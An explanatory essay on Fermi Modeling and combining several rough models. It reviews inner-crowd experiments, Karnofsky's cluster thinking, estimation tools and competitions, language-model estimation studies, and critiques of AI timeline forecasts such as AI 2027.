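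In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They defend their own measure by arguing that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that the instructions were meant to overcome this reluctance. But a different answer is useful only if it makes the average more accurate, and these data are too ambiguous to show that the instructions had that effect.

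Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how hard the question is. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,884 people. Some participants made their second guess by imagining how a friend with very different opinions would answer. This made a person's two guesses much less alike, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for ordinary second guesses. In the last experiment, imagining the friend helped more than an ordinary second guess on 13 of 15 hard questions but on only 5 of 15 easy ones. When the first guess is already close, combining it with a very different one usually makes the estimate worse. The experimenters could tell which questions were hard only from many people's answers, which someone planning their own social life doesn't have.

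The experiment closest to Fermi Modeling is in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024). In it, 285 people estimated facts about animals twice, such as how long a red fox lives. Before giving their second estimate, one group thought of similar animals, picked two they knew well, estimated the same property for those, and used the results to revise their first answer. This resembles moving from a question to a broader category and back. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by 2.6 percent for people who could see their first answer and 3.9 percent for those who could not.

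These were the largest gains in the experiment, but they came mainly from a minority of participants who improved a lot. When Gomilsek and colleagues left out the top and bottom fifths of participants, the gains fell to about 1 percent or less. Assuming the first answer was wrong did slightly better in that analysis, with gains of about 1.4 to 1.6 percent. The difference between the two strategies was not statistically significant in either analysis.

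Using another strategy also did little to correct overconfidence. People gave ranges they were supposed to be 90 percent sure of, but only about a third contained the true value, and the second attempt was hardly better. A person can therefore be far too confident even when several rough models agree.

In this experiment too, asking another participant was usually better than asking oneself again. That favors the team version of Fermi Modeling, which Tyre recommends but does not require. Team members list frames alone, share them, and then each build and apply models for some of the frames. Listing frames alone keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else's ideas.

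### Sequence and cluster thinking

The further reading in Tyre's text includes *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay Holden Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Karnofsky describes two ways to make a decision. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every question into a single model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.

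His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then discounts for uncertainty by dividing the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins because the number of possible future lives is so large. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak argument for the space charity and puts more trust in expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the track record of similar charities, which all favor vaccines.

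Karnofsky's main worry about single models is that one mistake can ruin them. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. The argument depends on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If just one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed an unlikely condition, the conclusion would be badly wrong. The joined friendship formula has the same weakness, but it is easier to check because it has only three factors.

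Karnofsky admits that limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can also lead to strange results, such as giving "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important." A person who always limits the weight of such arguments may ignore an unusual one that is correct.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, gives a numerical example of the weighing. Alice is deciding whether to put $1,000 into a friend's startup. Based on her own guess at the chance of a huge success, the investment is worth $20,000, but she has almost no confidence in that guess. The usual returns of similar investors suggest $1,454, and the opinions of two friends suggest $500. The ordinary average of these figures is about $7,300. Jacob Steinhardt, who did the calculations, instead gave each model a probability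 distribution and combined the distributions by taking the geometric mean of their densities. The median of the combined distribution was $960.

Making the optimistic model far more extreme but also far less certain, with a value of $10⁵⁰, lowered the median to $896. Making it more reliable, with an 80 percent chance that the investment was worth at least $10,000, raised the median to $6,569. So in this method, a model's reliability matters more than the size of its claim. Using the median contributes to that result, because a median doesn't depend on how large the rare successes are, and those successes are the usual reason to invest in a startup.

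Tyre's majority vote resembles cluster thinking, but it lacks the weights and usually lacks independent evidence. Two of Alice's three models use outside information, while M1 and M2 both use one person's guesses. Asking regulars at the meetup and the class how many friends they made there would add a perspective with different errors and probably improve the decision more than another formula would.

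Karnofsky considers sequence thinking better for generating ideas, exposing assumptions and understanding a subject deeply, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between known options. In the friendship example, the joined formula worked well for understanding the problem, because it showed why going back to one good match beats meeting more strangers. But before giving up the meetup for a year, the person should also consider whether they enjoy the class enough to keep attending.

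## Use in effective altruism and AI safety

Published accounts of people using Fermi Modeling are rare. Two LessWrong posts that link to Tyre's text used parts of it, and a reviewer described trying the technique without much success. Rough estimates in general are much more common in effective altruism and AI safety, and some forecasters in those fields compare several models of the same question. Their methods resemble Fermi Modeling, but there is no evidence that they got them from Habryka or Tyre.

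### People who used Tyre's text

A post from October 2020 about how to judge experts links to Tyre's text and contains what its author calls a "Fermi pseudo equation":

Expertise = data × motivation × compute × effective thinking × time

The author took the factors loosely from AI theory, where "compute" means processing power. The equation is most useful when an expert has no long track record to check, and readers can also use it as a checklist. An online calculator with guessed weights covers cases ranging from Einstein to a dog that briefly considers the topic.

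The equation looks like the models in Tyre's instructions, and treating an expert as a learning system is a good example of a reference frame. The equation also passes the check at zero, since nobody becomes an expert with no data or no time. A commenter suggested judging experts by their results instead, for example by whether they predict better than a simple extrapolation, while allowing for luck. If millions of people play the stock market, a few will get rich without skill. A formula based on results would have given readers a second model to compare with the only one they had.

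The other post, *AI Forecasting & Threat Modeling Workshop*, is an April 2021 announcement seeking new members for an online group. The group met for about an hour a week to better understand the risks of advanced AI. Its exercises included probability estimates, fictional scenarios, and "fermi modeling scenarios", with Tyre's text as the example. The announcement includes none of the models, so readers can't tell whether the exercise improved anyone's forecasts.

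The most detailed account of trying Fermi Modeling is a review written for LessWrong's 2020 Review, in which users looked back at that year's posts and voted on them. The reviewer had attempted the technique a few times but had never carried it through to the end, and had usually struggled to reach conclusions that felt right. Using several frames and starting with an inferior model still seemed "clearly" useful to the reviewer, who could not tell whether the technique was less valuable than it looked or just needed more practice.

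The choice of questions may explain part of the difficulty. The reviewer had seen Habryka use Fermi Modeling on questions such as how many people would get COVID, where the answer eventually becomes known, at least roughly, and people can check which models worked. The reviewer's own questions were more like how much donors should pay for the LessWrong Review compared with the team's other projects, which has no answer to check. The reviewer proposed a web app with many practice problems and admitted to never having practiced on questions with easily verified answers. Such an app would train people to estimate quantities but would do less to teach them which frames to choose when nobody has said what to count.

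This is one person's experience, and the reviewer learned the technique from the text without attending a workshop. It is still more informative than the other two cases because the reviewer sympathized with the method and tried it on real decisions.

### Classes and workshops

Sempere taught Fermi estimation in 2022 at ESPR, a summer camp, to prepare students for an estimation tournament. For six of his questions, his notes give both his own range and an outside figure, which fell within his range four times. His range for the television host Tucker Carlson's daily audience was 3.6 to 25 million, just above the outside figure of about 3 million. His range for the membership of the Chinese Communist Party was 5 to 30 million, far below the outside figure of at least 96 million. That error came from one factor, his assumption that at most 3 percent of the population were members.

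A second model did not always help him. He first estimated that between 67,000 and 3.4 million people in the United Kingdom had COVID. He then checked this with a more detailed model based on daily deaths, which gave 30,000 to 680,000. A national survey estimated the number at 1.3 million, which was within his first range but above the second.

When a reader asked whether the students had become more accurate, Sempere answered, "Not really." He thought there had been too little time and that a class like this mostly works by getting students interested.

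His notes also include a sketch of a proof that splitting a problem produces better estimates. He describes each factor's uncertainty on a logarithmic scale and divides the spread by the mean. This ratio shrinks as he multiplies more factors together, which he takes as a gain in accuracy. But on a logarithmic scale the ratio depends on the unit. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 people is 3, but it is 0 if people are counted in thousands. A guess that is off by a factor of two is equally wrong in either unit, so the ratio is a poor measure of accuracy and the proof fails.

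Another workshop, for beginners in effective altruism, included an example of different models for the same question. Its organizer explained in a comment how to get a quick range by running one formula with best, worst and middle guesses. For the total length of a podcast, the middle guess of 100 episodes of 2 hours gives 200 hours, and the other guesses give 135 and 450. All three figures depend on the same formula, so if the organizer forgot that the podcast has a second feed, they would all be too low.

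The *AI Forecasting online workshop* used a group format closer to Tyre's team version. Participants collected outside views, made guesses, split the question into parts and wrote silently in a shared document. About 20 people had tried it when the organizer advertised a new session, and most had found it effective and fun. The organizer did not report whether the forecasts were accurate.

### Software and a competition

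Guesstimate, a website, and Squiggle, a small programming language, automate the kind of calculation with ranges that Sempere used to count armed conflicts.

Squiggle can also mix the results of different models with chosen weights. Suppose one source estimates that a toad will lay 50 eggs and another estimates 5,000. A single range between those numbers puts the middle near 500. An equal mixture puts most of the probability near 50 and near 5,000, and little in between. The mixture is better if one source is right and the other is wrong, because it preserves their disagreement.

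A newer tool, Squiggle AI, has a language model write the estimate. QURI, the group behind Squiggle, ran the $300 Fermi Model Competition in February 2025 and encouraged people to let AI do most of the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, and QURI averaged the scores. Surprise counted for 40 percent, while robustness, model quality, and relevance to the rationalist and effective altruism communities counted for 20 percent each. QURI could deduct up to the whole score if an entry seemed designed to please the judge, but it never made such a deduction.

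These criteria suit a search for interesting ideas better than a test of accuracy, because wrong estimates are often more surprising than right ones and surprise counted for twice as much as robustness. The winner, dmartin80, estimated that climate migration could lead to nearly 300,000 additional patents worth about $148 billion over 30 years. dmartin80 had developed the estimate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also judged it. QURI first announced kairos_ as the winner, but a participant found an error in the score calculations. After correcting it, QURI gave kairos_ an extra $100 prize for second place.

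Another entry shows how a formula can hide a guess. It asked how many lives people in the West could save each year by giving 10 percent of their income to effective charities:

Lives saved = maximum × (1 − e^(−donations ÷ scale))

The entrant guessed a maximum of 12 million lives, donations of $4 trillion and a scale of $100 billion. Donations divided by the scale is 40, and e⁻⁴⁰ is practically zero, so the answer is just the guessed maximum of 12 million. Halving the donations would not change it. The formula correctly expresses the idea that charities run out of good uses for money, but nearly all the uncertainty is in the maximum, which the formula does not estimate.

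### How well language models estimate

If a person can ask a language model for thirty estimates in a minute, building many Fermi models takes very little effort, but the benefit depends on how much the errors have in common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 Fermi questions. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12 to 34 percent of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 percent.

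Combining thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. The errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. When the models discussed their answers, they agreed much more closely afterward, but the error they shared on each question stayed almost the same.

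Two of the experiments come closer to Fermi Modeling. In one, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the five models in a team different templates for breaking down a problem. This lowered the team's error by 4.6 percent, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six such changes. In the other, the models only listed factors and a program multiplied them. The share of answers off by more than 100-fold rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent. The program's arithmetic was correct, so the errors came from the factors.

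Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made up of copies of each model, but it did not clearly beat copies of the best model alone. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) took the median of 30 guesses from a single model on each of 15 questions about objects in containers. This helped weak models a lot but did not help the strongest.

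Language models have also given overconfident estimates. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for ranges with a 99 percent chance of containing the answer, but only about 65 percent of the ranges did. One model's 90 percent ranges contained the answer as often as its 99 percent ranges. The researchers corrected the overconfidence by measuring how far the ranges missed on other questions with known answers, then widening new ranges to match. A person with enough scored practice could adjust their own ranges the same way.

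These tests cover models well behind the leading ones of December 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off extended reasoning. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested six models that were then at the frontier and found their estimates about as informative as five samples from the real data. Such estimates are useful when someone has no data, but a very small survey would do as well.

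### Forecasts based on the brain

People who forecast AI progress often build several models, and the older ones show that such models can have a lot in common. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reviews attempts to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In one family of forecasts, forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, then predict when developers will have that much.

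Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's way of estimating the training compute required and added the effect of AI on AI research. With Davidson's settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. GATE, a model by the research group Epoch, also used this method and predicted 2034.

The later models improved on Cotra's by adding a feedback loop she had left out. But all three used the same brain comparison, so someone who treated them as separate evidence about it would have counted it three times. The inputs also mattered a great deal. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating his model for this moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

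### AI 2027 and the check at the extremes

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of its two timeline models used the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, the horizon started at 15 minutes and kept doubling, at first every 4.5 months, until it was long enough for AI to replace human programmers. One forecaster put that threshold at 1.5 months and another at 10 years.

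The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling and about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On the second curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away, which gives these times before any other adjustments:

| | Tasks of 1.5 months | Tasks of 10 years |
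|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters disagreed greatly about how capable the AI had to be, but on the accelerating curve that difference changes the date by only eight months.

A computational physicist criticized this curve on the Effective Altruism Forum. As *n* grows, the formula approaches but never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had checked the extremes by changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's median date was then 2035, and its most likely date was still in 2026. The physicist also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10 percent figure as certain, although it strongly affected the result.

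Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed with some points, dropped one of his arguments for the curve, and included uncertainty about the 10 percent figure in a later version, but he still disagreed about method. The AI Futures Project later defended the curve's general shape by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the trend has to reach infinity at some point. This is a reasonable argument for some accelerating curve, but it doesn't support a date 45 months after the start.

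The project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one first predicts when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast it will improve itself after that. It runs many simulations with different settings, some based on data and others on intuition. Its predicted date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modeled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new data.

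Lifland's settings for the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

The new model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published a version with 8 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The simpler model gave a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development, without requiring full automation of coding or superhuman research judgment. It was useful because it left out assumptions that critics might reject and still predicted extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s.

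### Three methods that agreed

By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding. Alongside the time horizon, it used the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

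They also published a simple version of the uplift method that would fit into a Fermi Modeling session. Kokotajlo guessed that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that automated coding required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as adjusted surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested, the growth would take 15 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take about 44 months.

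In the August update, Kokotajlo was "struck" that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. He had chosen the settings without working out the results in his head. He also mentioned a comparison between the *AI 2027* scenario and reality. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and later revised this to 75 percent, which pointed to automated coding in mid-2027.

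The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person guessed the settings for all three methods, and all three used the same larger model for the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on research. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their views. Revenue and coding speed provide different data, so the new methods reduced the dependence on time horizons, but they could not reveal an error in the parts of the model that all three used.

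### The update of November 2026

METR reported in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given this a probability below 4 percent.

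The forecasters responded with several simple models and a filtered version of the main one, which kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The table shows the date each method predicts for AI that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
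| Extending Anthropic's chart of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Main model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

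The simple models were clearly useful here because several of them leave out any further speed-up from automation and still predict 2027 or 2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop that nobody has measured well. They also help check the filtered model, whose early date comes from simulations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August. A model that was wrong about the speed-up may also be wrong about what follows it. When the forecasters also required the simulations to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the filtered model predicted a later date because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

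The six forecasts in the table are not independent. The first method is a simplified version of the main model, and METR's estimate was the biggest influence on the forecasters' views. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it is close to 1.3 times, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.
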